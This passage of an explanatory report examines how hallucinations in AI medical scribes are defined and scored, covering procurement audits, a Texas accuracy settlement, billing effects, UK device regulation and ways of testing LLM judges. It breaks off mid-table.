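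Their reading fits the scoring table. Accepting vendors' assurances and giving accuracy 4% of the marks are bigger problems for a buyer than an overly strict definition of hallucination.

#### A minimum score for accuracy

The definition of hallucination could matter more in future purchases. The Auditor General recommended giving accuracy, security and bias more weight and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the heavier weights, saying the existing ones were appropriate when combined with its mandatory requirements. It accepted the minimum scores and promised to set them in the technical stage of future AI purchases, though it named only security and privacy controls as their purpose.

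If those thresholds cover accuracy, an inflated count could disqualify a vendor however well it did on everything else. Evaluators would then need to agree on what counts as a hallucination, and the audit is unclear about this. Its glossary defines hallucinations as outputs that are "made up, fabricated or not based on the actual data provided". A diagnosis that follows from the patient's symptoms is arguably based on the data. But in the audit's examples, a step counts as fabricated because nobody mentioned it, which is closer to the strict rule. Two evaluators could therefore both follow the audit and reach opposite verdicts on the same scribe.

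A later national programme tested products more directly. Canada Health Infoway, which promotes digital health, offered up to 10,000 primary care clinicians a funded one-year scribe licence, according to the C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026). An advisory group set clinical, business, privacy and security requirements and took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. *Scaling Up* does not give a limit for hallucinations.

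Demand was high anyway, with more than 6,000 clinicians registering within two days and more than 10,000 within two weeks. In an independent evaluation, roughly 90% of clinicians rated the scribe as valuable, and about 80% reported a significant reduction in cognitive load. These ratings measure how useful clinicians found the scribe, and a useful scribe can still invent an occasional finding. But the ratings and registrations suggest that strict hallucination scores have done little to hold back adoption in Canada.

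### Fewer than one in 100,000

In the Texas case, Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold software that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces over allegations that the company had made false and misleading statements about accuracy and safety. According to the press release, the investigation found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing, said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and complained that the press release misrepresented the agreement, Legal Newsline reported. The settlement carried no financial penalty, and no court ruled on the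 allegations.

The advertised figure depends heavily on the word "severe" and on the unit. In a press release about its first million AI-written summaries, Pieces Technologies gave its target as less than one severe error per million summaries generated, so the denominator was evidently summaries, not claims. The clinicians in Asgari and colleagues' study found about 19 major hallucinations per 100 notes, or 19,000 per 100,000. The products, tasks and definitions differ, and Asgari and colleagues were testing prompts they later improved, but no plausible difference in quality accounts for a gap of that size. Most of it must come from what the evaluators counted as severe and how thoroughly they checked.

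To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a severe hallucination, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. For the company's target of one in a million, they would have to check about three million, three times as many as the company had written when it announced the target. An automatic checker could get through that many, but the measured rate would depend on how well the checker recognises severe errors.

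If the Attorney General was right, hospitals risked trusting the product too much, which is the opposite of the mistake Augnito warns about. The press release doesn't identify a hospital that bought the software because of the advertised rate, so this case is also only suggestive evidence about buyers' decisions.

The remedy would help against either mistake. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure that hospital staff understood how far to rely on them. If it advertises a metric for its generative AI, it must also explain what the metric means and how it was calculated. A hospital that received the same information about a strict rate of 35% would learn that the figure included diagnoses the doctor had never said aloud, and could then decide how much that mattered.

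### Has a strict rate ever sunk a good system?

*Beyond Literal Summarization* cites no example of a buyer rejecting a good system because of a strict hallucination rate, and its experiment didn't compare models. Neither the Ontario audit nor the Texas settlement involved such a rejection.

That isn't strong evidence that it never happens. Hospitals rarely publish their reasons for turning a product down, and a vendor that lost a contract over its hallucination rate has good reason not to disclose it. The mistake is most likely, and least visible, when a company building a scribe chooses its language model. The company may compare several models on a leaderboard or an in-house test and drop the ones with high rates before a hospital sees them. If it uses a strict rule, it could discard model A and build its product on model B, and the hospital would have no way of knowing.

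Individual doctors make choices like this too. Ian Pun, a family physician in Toronto, built a scribe that runs on his own computers. He told Glauser that it doesn't hallucinate, apart from transcription errors, if he instructs it to use only the transcript and infer nothing about the patient. He seems happy with the result, and a doctor who writes his own assessments may lose nothing by it. But he is judging the scribe by what it adds, so he wouldn't notice if it left out a useful inference.

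## When should a note contain only what was said?

Ian Pun told his scribe to use the transcript and infer nothing, which is the right rule for most of a clinical note. Readers take a note as a record of what the patient said and what the clinician found, thought and decided, so a medically sound statement can still be false as a record. Diagnoses are the main exception, because a doctor who reads a suggested diagnosis and agrees with it has then made that diagnosis. The rule is the wrong test for software designed to suggest diagnoses or to play a patient in a training exercise.

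### True of the patient, false about the doctor

Suppose tests confirm that the man with stomach pain has an ulcer, as the scribe inferred. The note should still record what his doctor thought at the first visit. The doctor may have suspected reflux and ordered the breath test as a precaution, or may have been worried about cancer and didn't want to name it before the results came back. In either case, a note that listed "peptic ulcer disease" would misreport the doctor's thinking, even though the patient has the disease.

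Later readers rely on the note to show what the doctor concluded. A colleague who finds a diagnosis in the record will assume that someone weighed the evidence and reached it, and may stop looking for other causes. If the pain turns out to be cancer, a lawyer could use the note to argue that the doctor settled on an ulcer too early. Medical Protection, which advises and defends doctors in legal disputes, reminds them in *AI scribe tools are missing essential non-verbal cues* (2026) that they are responsible for making sure AI-drafted notes "accurately reflect the consultation".

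An inference-accepting rule can't catch a plausible but wrong guess at the doctor's opinion, because it accepts any conclusion a trained clinician would reasonably draw, whatever this doctor was thinking. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the instructions for Augnito's second judge state that a diagnosis can be valid without the physician naming it. The strict rule does catch the error, but it also flags every case in which the scribe guessed the doctor's opinion correctly.

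### Findings nobody obtained, tests nobody ordered

Examination findings leave less room for inference than diagnoses do. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes a Stanford emergency department where an AI scribe already fills in the history, physical examination, results, and assessment and plan from a recording of the conversation. If a doctor presses on a patient's abdomen and says nothing, the recording holds no evidence of what the doctor felt.

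An invented normal finding is dangerous partly because it is usually correct. Suppose that 1 in 100 patients with certain symptoms has an abdominal mass, and that an examination detects 80% of masses and gives no false positives. Of every 100 such patients, 99.2 on average would have a normal examination, including 0.2 with a mass that the doctor missed.

**risk of a mass after a real normal examination = 0.2 / 99.2 ≈ 0.2%**

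**risk of a mass after an invented normal examination = 1%**

A scribe that wrote "no masses found" for every patient would be right 99 times in 100, but a colleague who trusted the note would think the risk was a fifth of its true level.

If a note lists a test that nobody ordered, a colleague may wait for a result that will never come, or assume that it was normal because nobody called. The Ontario evaluators objected to additions of this kind. The entry is no more acceptable if the test was good practice, because readers are then less likely to notice it. If the doctor forgot a test that guidelines call for, a scribe that adds it to the note also hides the lapse from anyone who might have corrected it.

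### Diagnoses that raise the bill

In the United States, notes help determine payment. Insurers generally pay clinics more for complex visits and hospitals more for patients with certain additional diagnoses. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older people, the government pays insurers more for members with more recorded illness. An inferred diagnosis can therefore increase a payment without changing the patient's care.

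Hospital claim rules nearly require that the clinician dealt with the condition. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* explains that a secondary diagnosis must be a significant condition that affected the patient's care, for example by requiring clinical evaluation. A condition that no clinician considered will rarely qualify, even if the patient had it. For outpatient visits, clinics following the official US coding guidelines should not code a diagnosis that the record calls only "probable" or "suspected". If the sample consultation had taken place in an American clinic, a scribe that dropped the word "suspected" could have turned a claim for abdominal pain into a claim for an ulcer.

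Billing seems to rise when doctors adopt AI scribes, though estimates of the increase vary a lot. The most careful estimate comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), which compared 698 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, before and after adoption. Adopters billed an extra 1.81 relative value units (the units US insurers use to price medical services) per week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor.

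Much of that gain probably came from seeing more patients. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week and billed only 0.04 more RVUs per visit. If an average visit is worth more than about 1.1 RVUs, the additional visits account for over half of the weekly increase. Insurers did not deny a larger share of the adopters' claims. Holmgren and colleagues say further research is needed to establish whether the extra billing reflects more care or accurate coding rather than upcoding (billing for more than the care justifies). The doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

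The UCSF gain works out at about $250 a month per doctor. A JAMA study of five academic centres found $167 a month per clinician, according to Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026). In *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, Bruce (2026) reports a figure of $1,004 per provider at another health system.

*Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) cites a Texas Oncology study in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with ambient scribes. At Riverside Health in Virginia, diagnoses that count towards Medicare Advantage payments rose by 14% per visit, although that figure comes from the website of Abridge, which supplied the scribe.

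Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* followed six health systems from 2018 to 2024. The share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. The rise may not be due to AI scribes, because the study had no comparison group, much of the period came before the recent surge in ambient scribes, and the coding rules changed in 2021. Trilliant Health considers fuller documentation a more likely explanation than fraud.

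*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) looked for diagnoses that became more common without a matching change in treatment. It used claims from Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers, which have an interest in showing that hospitals overbill. In one group of hospitals, the share of maternity admissions coded with anaemia from blood loss rose from 4.0% to 12.3% in under three years, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

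Some of this may be catching up, since the other hospitals already used the code in 7.9% of maternity admissions, and mild anaemia often needs only iron. It is harder to explain in these ways why an audit by one of the insurers found that fewer than 20% of the maternity cases at a hospital system with unusually steep growth met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, reports that a later BCBS study put the added cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025.

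Hospitals dispute the insurers' interpretation. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points to an ageing population, more chronic disease and simpler care moving out of hospitals. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, said the BCBS maternity study appeared to treat more accurate documentation as aggressive coding. The study also covered a period when hospitals were adopting software that searches records for billable diagnoses, so scribes may have contributed little to the rise.

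These three studies cannot show whether scribes infer billable diagnoses, because Holmgren and colleagues, Trilliant Health, and Wennberg and colleagues all relied on claims or data from electronic records. An additional diagnosis in those data might be the scribe's inference, or something the doctor said aloud but would once have been too busy to type. Only the inference would break the strict rule.

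Telling them apart requires comparing notes with recordings, and Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that do this. The strict rule makes such audits easier, because an auditor with a recording can check whether anyone mentioned anaemia without debating whether the patient's symptoms suggested it. But GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, warns that some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, and that few independent studies have evaluated the tools' accuracy.

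Limiting notes to what was said wouldn't settle the argument over cost, though. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026) concludes that more intensive coding would raise spending even if every code were accurate.

### Where the UK regulator draws the line

On 29 July 2026, the MHRA published guidance on which ambient voice products count as medical devices. It uses examples to explain the boundary, and in several of them the classification depends on whether the software adds anything to what was said.

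| What the manufacturer intends the product to do | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Summarise a consultation for the clinician to review, adding nothing beyond the discussion | No |
| Suggest clinical codes by matching terms that someone explicitly mentioned | No |
| Offer "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
| Draft a report from dictation and test results, and recommend diagnoses | Yes |
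| Order follow-up tests without the clinician's confirmation | Yes |

The coding example is close to a strict rule. The product may match the name of a condition to a code, but it may not deduce a diagnosis from implicit information. In the sample consultation, it could suggest codes for high blood pressure and a penicillin allergy, but it would have no business suggesting one for the patient's supposed ulcer. (A crude word-matcher might suggest one anyway, because the patient mentioned his father's ulcers.)

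The manufacturer's intended purpose determines whether a product is a medical device. The MHRA looks for that purpose in the instructions, labelling and promotional material. In one example, a scribe only summarises, like the first product in the table, but the manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". That claim makes it a medical device. If the manufacturer promotes a feature that suggests diagnoses, a disclaimer that the product is not for diagnosis won't keep it outside the regulations.

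Hallucinations don't by themselves change a product's regulatory status. If a scribe intended only for summaries occasionally adds a diagnosis, the MHRA does not treat this unintended output as a new purpose. But it expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to consider what a reasonable user would expect. If a scribe added diagnoses to most notes, its manufacturer would have trouble arguing that they were unintended.

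Device makers must comply with the medical device regulations, and a product that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis falls into class IIa, which requires certification by an approved body. A UK company that wants to avoid this has a commercial reason to build a scribe that adds nothing to what was said. A scribe deliberately built to name diagnoses that the doctor hadn't, as Augnito's second judge allows, would be more likely to count as a device. But the guidance is about which products need regulating, so it doesn't settle what makes a good note.

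#### Decision support in all but name

The Royal College of Physicians objects that the distinction doesn't hold in practice, because doctors use the summaries when they make a diagnosis, choose a treatment or assign a code. The College finds it hard to argue that the software isn't providing "decision support in all but name". It also warns that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how companies market them. The MHRA's example, in which only one of two identical scribes counts as a device, supports that warning.

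This objection also exposes a weakness in the strict rule. A product that "adds nothing" to what was said may still influence a diagnosis through what it leaves out. If the sample note mentioned the wine but not the ibuprofen, every claim in it could pass a strict check, yet a colleague would be less likely to think of an ulcer caused by painkillers.

The College still wants scribes to help doctors order the right tests and produce coded data, within a regulated framework. Previously, suppliers had to register their products as class I devices, the lowest-risk category, to join the NHS's list of self-certified scribes. The College fears that without device regulation, more of the responsibility for errors will fall on individual clinicians and hospitals. According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other doctors and patient advocates were also dismayed, partly because the guidance relies on doctors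 to judge the accuracy of products they haven't been trained to assess.

The line may move, because the MHRA is revising the wider device regulations and in October the government accepted all 44 recommendations from a national commission on AI regulation (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026).

### What a doctor's approval can fix

The usual argument against strictness is that a scribe writes only a draft. NHS England's letter to NHS organisations, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), states that users remain responsible for reviewing, validating and approving the output before anyone relies on it for patient care. If the doctor reads "peptic ulcer disease" in the draft and agrees, the note becomes an accurate record of the doctor's opinion. The same is true of a suggested test if the doctor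 then orders it.

A doctor's approval can't make up for a missing examination in the same way. A doctor who never felt the patient's abdomen can't make "no masses found" true by signing the note. This is a good reason to apply the strict rule more firmly to findings than to diagnoses.

The reply also depends on doctors reading drafts carefully, and research on planted errors gives reason to doubt that they do. A plausible diagnosis may be even easier to miss than an invented drug, because it looks like something the doctor would have written. In its letter, NHS England tells hospital boards to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Stanford's notes include a section documenting that the clinician reviewed them, but it can't show how closely.

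Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, rather than regulation. His employer would benefit if regulators agreed. Training is still worthwhile, but checking the output takes up some of the time doctors adopted the tool to save.

Another reply is that an assessment without interpretation is useless. *Beyond Literal Summarization* calls it "standard and necessary" to record working diagnoses in the assessment, even if the clinician never says them aloud. This is largely right about the finished note. If the assessment of the man in the sample consultation contained only "upper abdominal pain", his next doctor would learn nothing from it beyond what was in the history. But the doctor can add the diagnosis in a few seconds by saying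 or typing it, so the finished note's need for one is a weak argument for letting the software write it as though the doctor had made it.

A stronger version of the argument is that, as Dai and colleagues point out, busy clinicians often leave out longstanding conditions and understate how complex their decisions were. A scribe that never goes beyond the conversation will reproduce those gaps.

The scribe could instead show its inferences as suggestions. "Peptic ulcer disease?" would appear beside the draft with the evidence for it, and would stay out of the record until the doctor accepted it. The doctor could then use the software's reasoning without anyone mistaking it for the doctor's own. Dai and colleagues recommend something similar for diagnoses and billing items, with automatic acceptance disabled so that the doctor must review each one.

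Suggestions don't remove the financial pressure, since a doctor can accept a profitable diagnosis with one click. According to Advisory Board, Bobby DuPre, an executive at the US health system FMOL Health, told reporters that scribes often suggest codes doctors might not have included on their own, which can increase payments.

In the UK, suggestions would also probably make the product a medical device. A company could therefore face heavier regulation for labelling a diagnosis as a suggestion, which is clearly safer for patients, than for a scribe that occasionally adds the same diagnosis to a draft by accident. The MHRA's demand for consistent behaviour limits how far a company could exploit this difference.

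### The same invention in a different job

In *Artificial intelligence in perioperative medicine education*, Trewren, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o play patients in five training cases about care around the time of surgery. They gave the model a written description of each case. Four trainee anaesthetists questioned it about the patient's history, examination and test results, and two reviewers checked all 547 answers.

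In 79 answers (14.4%), the model supplied information that wasn't in the case description. Under a strict rule, all 79 would be hallucinations. Trewren and colleagues counted an invented answer as a problem only if it was medically unreasonable, and they found none, so their hallucination rate was zero. The only answers they judged inappropriate were four refusals to give information that the description contained.

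These inventions were not valid inferences. One patient said he had smoked for about 20 years, and another said he took 30 units of long-acting insulin at night. No clinician could have worked out either figure from the case description. The answers were acceptable because the patients didn't exist, and the researchers had told the model to fill in background details so the conversations would feel realistic. The reviewers were also fairly forgiving. They accepted one answer they called improbable, reasoning that a real patient might not remember.

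Trewren and colleagues say the same behaviour would be unacceptable in a scribe, where they would class any plausible content that nobody had explicitly described as an "unfounded fabrication". An invented insulin dose in a real patient's record could lead to a wrong prescription. The "15 pack-year history" in Augnito's sample note closely resembles the simulated patient's invented 20 years of smoking, but in a clinical note it is an error.

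Software that helps with diagnosis needs a different rule. Its user wants a conclusion that isn't in the source, so a strict rule would penalise every useful answer. The user also knows that the suggestion comes from the software, so a diagnosis the doctor never mentioned isn't attributed to the doctor. But the facts behind the suggestion should still match the source. For the man with stomach pain, the software could reasonably suggest "Possible ulcer, given six months of daily ibuprofen", but not "Possible ulcer, given his low haemoglobin", because nobody has his blood results yet.

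| Task | Diagnosis nobody stated | Patient detail nobody stated |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a clinical note | Error unless the clinician adopts it | Error |
| Suggesting a diagnosis | Acceptable if medically sound | Error |
| Playing a patient for teaching | Depends on what the patient would know | Acceptable if plausible and harmless to the exercise |

One product may do more than one of these jobs. According to ASPE, a research office in the US health department, some scribes now also search a patient's history for potential diagnoses and suggest medication orders and billing codes. A hospital testing such a product would need to check the note against what happened in the consultation and judge whether the suggestions were medically sound. If the software can copy a suggestion into the note, the hospital should also check that a clinician accepted it first.

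## How can inference and fabrication be scored separately?

Evaluators can score inference and fabrication separately by sorting claims into several levels of support, instead of only "supported" and "hallucinated". The clearest cases are easy to sort, but claims with some evidence and not enough are harder. Augnito's sample note contains several of these. There is little evidence so far that automatic judges can sort such claims reliably.

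### Circumstantial inference

*Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for a statement that a conversation suggests but gives no direct evidence for. In one example, Cameron calls Peyton "Honey" and says there isn't enough time to come home. A language model's summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. That may be right, but Cameron could also be talking to a partner.

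They explain the pattern with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that people leave out what their listener already knows. Relatives don't tell each other that they are related, so anyone summarising their conversation has to infer it. Doctors and patients likewise talk about "your tablets" without naming the disease.

The study covered everyday conversations, not medical ones. Two linguists working as fact-checkers read summaries by GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, and marked passages that misrepresented the conversation or lacked evidence. Their markings overlapped by about 67%. One of the researchers, also a linguist, then sorted the marked passages by type.

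About 38% of the two models' errors were circumstantial inferences, compared with 1% for BART, an older and smaller model. The instructions had already excluded common knowledge and logical inferences, so the 38% includes only inferences that the fact-checkers thought went too far. Under a stricter rule, they would have flagged more inferences. The figure also depends on how one person sorted the errors.

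Automatic detectors did badly on the newer models' summaries. Ferracane and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed, so guessing gives 50%. Four older detectors scored between 40% and 50%. Asking ChatGPT whether a summary was consistent gave 60% to 62%. The best method used a separate prompt for each type of error, including one for circumstantial inference, and reached 70%. When used to locate the exact passages, however, it found only 31% of the faulty text, and only 36% of what it marked was faulty.

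These were 2023 models, and current ones would probably do better. But the gain from separate prompts suggests that a judge should check for inferences as a separate category rather than treat them as whatever is left after the obvious errors.

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) proposed sorting unsupported names and other details by whether world knowledge confirmed them. This works for a politician's first name, but world knowledge doesn't include whether a particular patient has an ulcer.

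### What most clinicians would infer

Ferracane and Lipton worked at the scribe company Abridge. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes its internal guidelines, which split the middle ground into two categories. The rest of this section uses the short labels in the table.

| Abridge's level | Short label | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Directly supported | Stated | The claim matches the transcript without meaningful assumptions |
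| Reasonable inference | Inferred | Other interpretations are highly unlikely, and most clinicians would confidently infer the same |
| Questionable inference | Questionable | The claim is plausible, but so are others, and most clinicians would not be confident |
| Unmentioned | Fabricated | The transcript neither states the claim nor gives any basis for inferring it |
| Contradiction | Contradicted | The claim conflicts with the transcript |

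The questionable level fills the gap in Augnito's five tiers. It covers stomach cancer, which the sample transcript hints at but doesn't establish.

Abridge grades severity separately. An unsupported claim is major if most clinicians would expect it to harm care or would see a non-trivial chance of substantial harm. It is moderate if some effect on care is plausible but substantial harm is unlikely, and minimal if it would make little or no difference. A questionable inference can therefore be graded as more severe than a contradiction.

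Whether an inference is reasonable or questionable depends on what "most clinicians" would do, and they may not agree. In an example from Abridge, a conversation covers continuing metformin and monitoring HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The note mentions diabetes, although nobody in the conversation did, and the company calls this a reasonable inference. But doctors also prescribe metformin for prediabetes, which is a plausible alternative. Ferracane and colleagues use almost the same example as a warning, because wrongly inferring diabetes matters more than wrongly inferring that two people are related.

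Evaluators can at least ask a panel of clinicians to vote on whether they would make the same inference. Suppose 90% of all clinicians would make it. A panel of five, chosen at random and voting independently, will have a majority in favour 99% of the time. If only 60% would make it, that figure falls to 68%, and the remaining panels would give the opposite label. A panel is therefore reliable in clear cases, but its verdict in borderline ones depends partly on chance, which is a good reason to publish the votes along with the verdict.

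#### Abridge's correction system

Abridge also uses its levels to revise notes before a clinician sees them. A language model trained on more than 50,000 examples assesses the support for each claim and writes out its reasoning. If it finds a claim unsupported, a second system corrects the claim, deletes it, or dismisses the finding as a false alarm. In the company's example, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro. The draft lists Prozac, and the system changes it to Lexapro.

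Because the system can dismiss a false alarm, it can keep a valid inference that a plain filter would remove. How often it dismisses alarms correctly is unclear. Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims in an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, but it gives no false-alarm rate.

Suppose a set of notes contains 950 acceptable claims and 50 unsupported ones. A detector that catches 97% of the unsupported claims might also flag 19 of the acceptable ones, or 190. The advertised 97% would be the same in both cases, but the second detector would send ten times as many acceptable claims for possible deletion. The 97% also combines all degrees of unsupported claim, so a detector could score high by catching the blatant ones.

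### Sorting Augnito's sample note

The note for the man with stomach pain is a good test of the scheme. It contains about 50 claims, counting repeated claims once. Of these, 36 appear in the transcript, either word for word or reworded. The table classifies the other 14, though a panel of clinicians could reasonably classify several differently.

| In the note | In the transcript | Level |
|---|---|---|
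| Alert | He answers every question sensibly | Inferred |
| Treat *H. pylori* if the test is positive | The doctor orders the test because the bacterium can cause ulcers | Inferred |
| Avoid penicillin when treating it | Penicillin gave him a rash | Inferred |
| Peptic ulcer disease | Symptoms, ibuprofen, father's ulcers, breath test | Questionable |
| Reflux disease | Burning that rises into the chest | Questionable |
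| In no acute distress | No vital signs and no comment on how he looks | Questionable |
| Took ibuprofen "often without food" | Took it with food "sometimes, but not always" | Questionable |
| Aged 54 | No age | Fabricated |
| 15 pack-years of smoking | About 15 years of smoking, no amount | Fabricated |
| Monitor blood pressure | Not mentioned | Fabricated |
| Consider a specialist referral | Not mentioned | Fabricated |
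| Consider an endoscopy | Not mentioned | Fabricated |
| Pain "frequently" wakes him | Pain "sometimes" wakes him | Contradicted |
| Reassess in 4–8 weeks | Follow up in four weeks, or sooner if worse | Contradicted |

Augnito's main example of a valid inference, peptic ulcer disease (PUD), counts as only questionable by Abridge's standard. Reflux or an inflamed stomach lining could cause the same symptoms, so other interpretations are not "highly unlikely". Adding the word "suspected" would probably move the diagnosis up a level, since most clinicians would at least suspect an ulcer. *Beyond Literal Summarization* uses a similar hedge, "Likely PUD", to illustrate its inference tier.

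The age shows why evaluators need to state everything the model was given. "54" is probably a stated fact if the model received the man's chart, but it is made up if the model received only the transcript. Scribes do invent such details. In an audit of three commercial products, Fox and colleagues found a note that described a patient called John Smith as "a 32-year-old woman".

The smoking history omits how many packs a day the man smoked, and that number could change whether he is screened for lung cancer. At half a pack a day he would have 7.5 pack-years, and at two packs a day he would have 30. In the United States, screening starts at 20 pack-years.

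"In no acute distress" fails Augnito's own condition because the transcript contains no vital signs. The man is well enough to hold a conversation, which is some evidence for the phrase, but he also describes his pain as "pretty bad".

A lenient judge can easily miss an error like the change from "sometimes" to "frequently". The claim matches the transcript in everything except frequency, so a judge looking for a paraphrase could accept it without checking that difference.

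#### Rules that conflict

Some of Augnito's instructions lead to opposite verdicts on the same claim. The second judge must flag any test or procedure that nobody mentioned. But the paper lists an HbA1c test, ordered for a patient with classic symptoms of diabetes, among the claims that the strict judge was wrong to flag. The test is a hallucination under the rule about unmentioned tests but a reasonable inference under the five-step protocol.

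The endoscopy in the sample note has the same problem. Nobody mentioned the procedure, but it is standard advice for persistent symptoms. The verdict depends on which instruction the judge applies first, so two judges with the same prompt could disagree without either making a mistake.

The judge's instructions could distinguish between findings and diagnoses. Tests, procedures, doses and examination findings would need an explicit source, while diagnoses could rest on inference if the note words them as suspicions. This would also catch a failure that Fox and colleagues found after a telephone consultation. The clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at that point but couldn't, yet the scribe wrote a physical examination section describing the rash, which may well have been real.

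Reporting separate rates also requires examples that clearly belong to their level. Augnito classifies an invented family history of diabetes as overreach, but it is a contradiction, so separate rates would count it under the wrong level.

### Testing a judge for leniency

Testers need to compare a judge's verdicts with clinicians' verdicts claim by claim to find out whether the judge recognises sound reasoning or just approves more claims of every kind.

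Even then, the percentage of matching verdicts is a poor measure. In the earlier example based on Augnito's averages, clinicians flag 104 of 1,000 claims, the judge flags 91, and 52 claims are in both groups. They also agree on the 857 claims that neither flagged.

**matching verdicts = (52 + 857) / 1,000 = 90.9%**

That sounds excellent, but a judge that approved every claim would score 89.6%. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

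**agreement expected by chance = 0.104 × 0.091 + 0.896 × 0.909 ≈ 82.4%**

**kappa = (90.9 − 82.4) / (100 − 82.4) ≈ 0.48**

This also happened in the scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, where two models judged the same 5,898 alleged errors. They agreed on 86.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.44 because both models rejected most of the allegations.

The two kinds of mistake are easier to interpret when testers report them separately. In the example with 1,000 claims, the judge misses half of what the clinicians flagged (52 of 104) and wrongly flags 4.4% of what they accepted (39 of 896). The miss rate matters most to a hospital worried about invented allergies, and the rate of wrong flags to a developer worried about overcorrection.

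Changing an LLM judge's prompt can help it catch more faulty texts but also make it wrongly flag more sound ones. Fox and colleagues tested two prompts on 300 clinical texts, 156 of which contained an error that physicians had labelled. The prompts were identical except that one also told the judge to check whether the text was complete. With that addition, the judge caught 96.8% of the faulty texts instead of 87.8%, but it also flagged 72.9% of the sound ones instead of 52.8%. When the researchers set both versions of the judge to flag 10% of the sound texts, both caught the same share of the faulty ones, which shows that the addition had made the judge stricter but no better at telling faulty texts from sound ones.

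Loosening a prompt could do the reverse, so Augnito's two judges need the same comparison. If both scored each claim instead of answering yes or no, testers could choose a cutoff for each judge so that it wrongly flagged, say, 5% of acceptable claims, and then see which caught more fabrications. If the second judge caught more, it would be better at telling fabrications from acceptable claims, not just less likely to flag claims in general.

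### Removing facts to create known errors

Clinicians' labels are expensive, and clinicians miss errors. Testers can plant errors so that they know which claims are wrong. They usually do this by changing the note. In *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) changed the conversation instead.

The Amazon researchers started with consultation transcripts and their notes from ACI-bench. A language model picked facts from each note, such as "knee pain", and rewrote the transcript to remove them. The note stayed the same, so each removed fact became an unsupported claim in the note. Medical scribes checked the 570 rewritten transcripts and corrected 428 lines.

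For comparison, BN and colleagues collected natural errors. Scribes labelled the statements in notes written by four language models as hallucinations, inferences, misunderstandings or correct. The researchers then measured the correlation (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) between each detector's score and the number of errors in a note.

| Detector | Removed facts | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|
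| FENICE, an existing entailment-based method | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| One prompt asking a language model for a count | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Language model comparing facts with the full transcript | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Language model comparing two lists of facts | 0.43 | 0.36 |

FENICE was the best of these four at detecting removed facts but the worst at finding natural errors. The detector that compares lists of facts did best on natural errors, but a correlation of 0.36 means that its score accounts for only about 13% of the variation in errors between notes.

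Correlation also doesn't measure how strict a detector is. If a detector flagged ten valid inferences in every note on top of the real errors, its correlation would stay the same, because adding a constant to every count doesn't affect correlation. The scribes had labelled inferences separately, but the researchers added them to the hallucinations and misunderstandings to get a single count, so a detector that correctly accepted the inferences would have scored worse. The original labels could support a much better test of whether a detector can tell inference from hallucination.

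#### Could a clinician still infer the missing fact?

Removing every mention of a fact doesn't always remove the evidence for it. If someone deleted "hypertension" from the sample transcript but left in the Zestril, a clinician would still have good reason to think the man had high blood pressure. The test set would count that claim as a known hallucination, and a judge that correctly accepted it would lose marks.

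BN and colleagues had scribes confirm that each fact was gone, but they don't report asking whether a clinician could infer it from what remained. That could vary a lot between facts, even among the three in their own example, that a patient is 35, male and hypertensive. A clinician can often infer a diagnosis from a prescription, but nobody can infer an exact age from a conversation.

Deleting a fact completely is hard. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Even a note with no facts removed may contain errors. All 45 ACI-bench notes that the team audited differed materially from their own transcripts, with an average of 7.1 discrepancies per note, including omissions.

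The surviving evidence can be put to use, though. Testers could keep one claim fixed and write several versions of the conversation, each with a different amount of support. For "suspected peptic ulcer disease", the set might look like this:

| Version of the consultation | Correct level |
|---|---|
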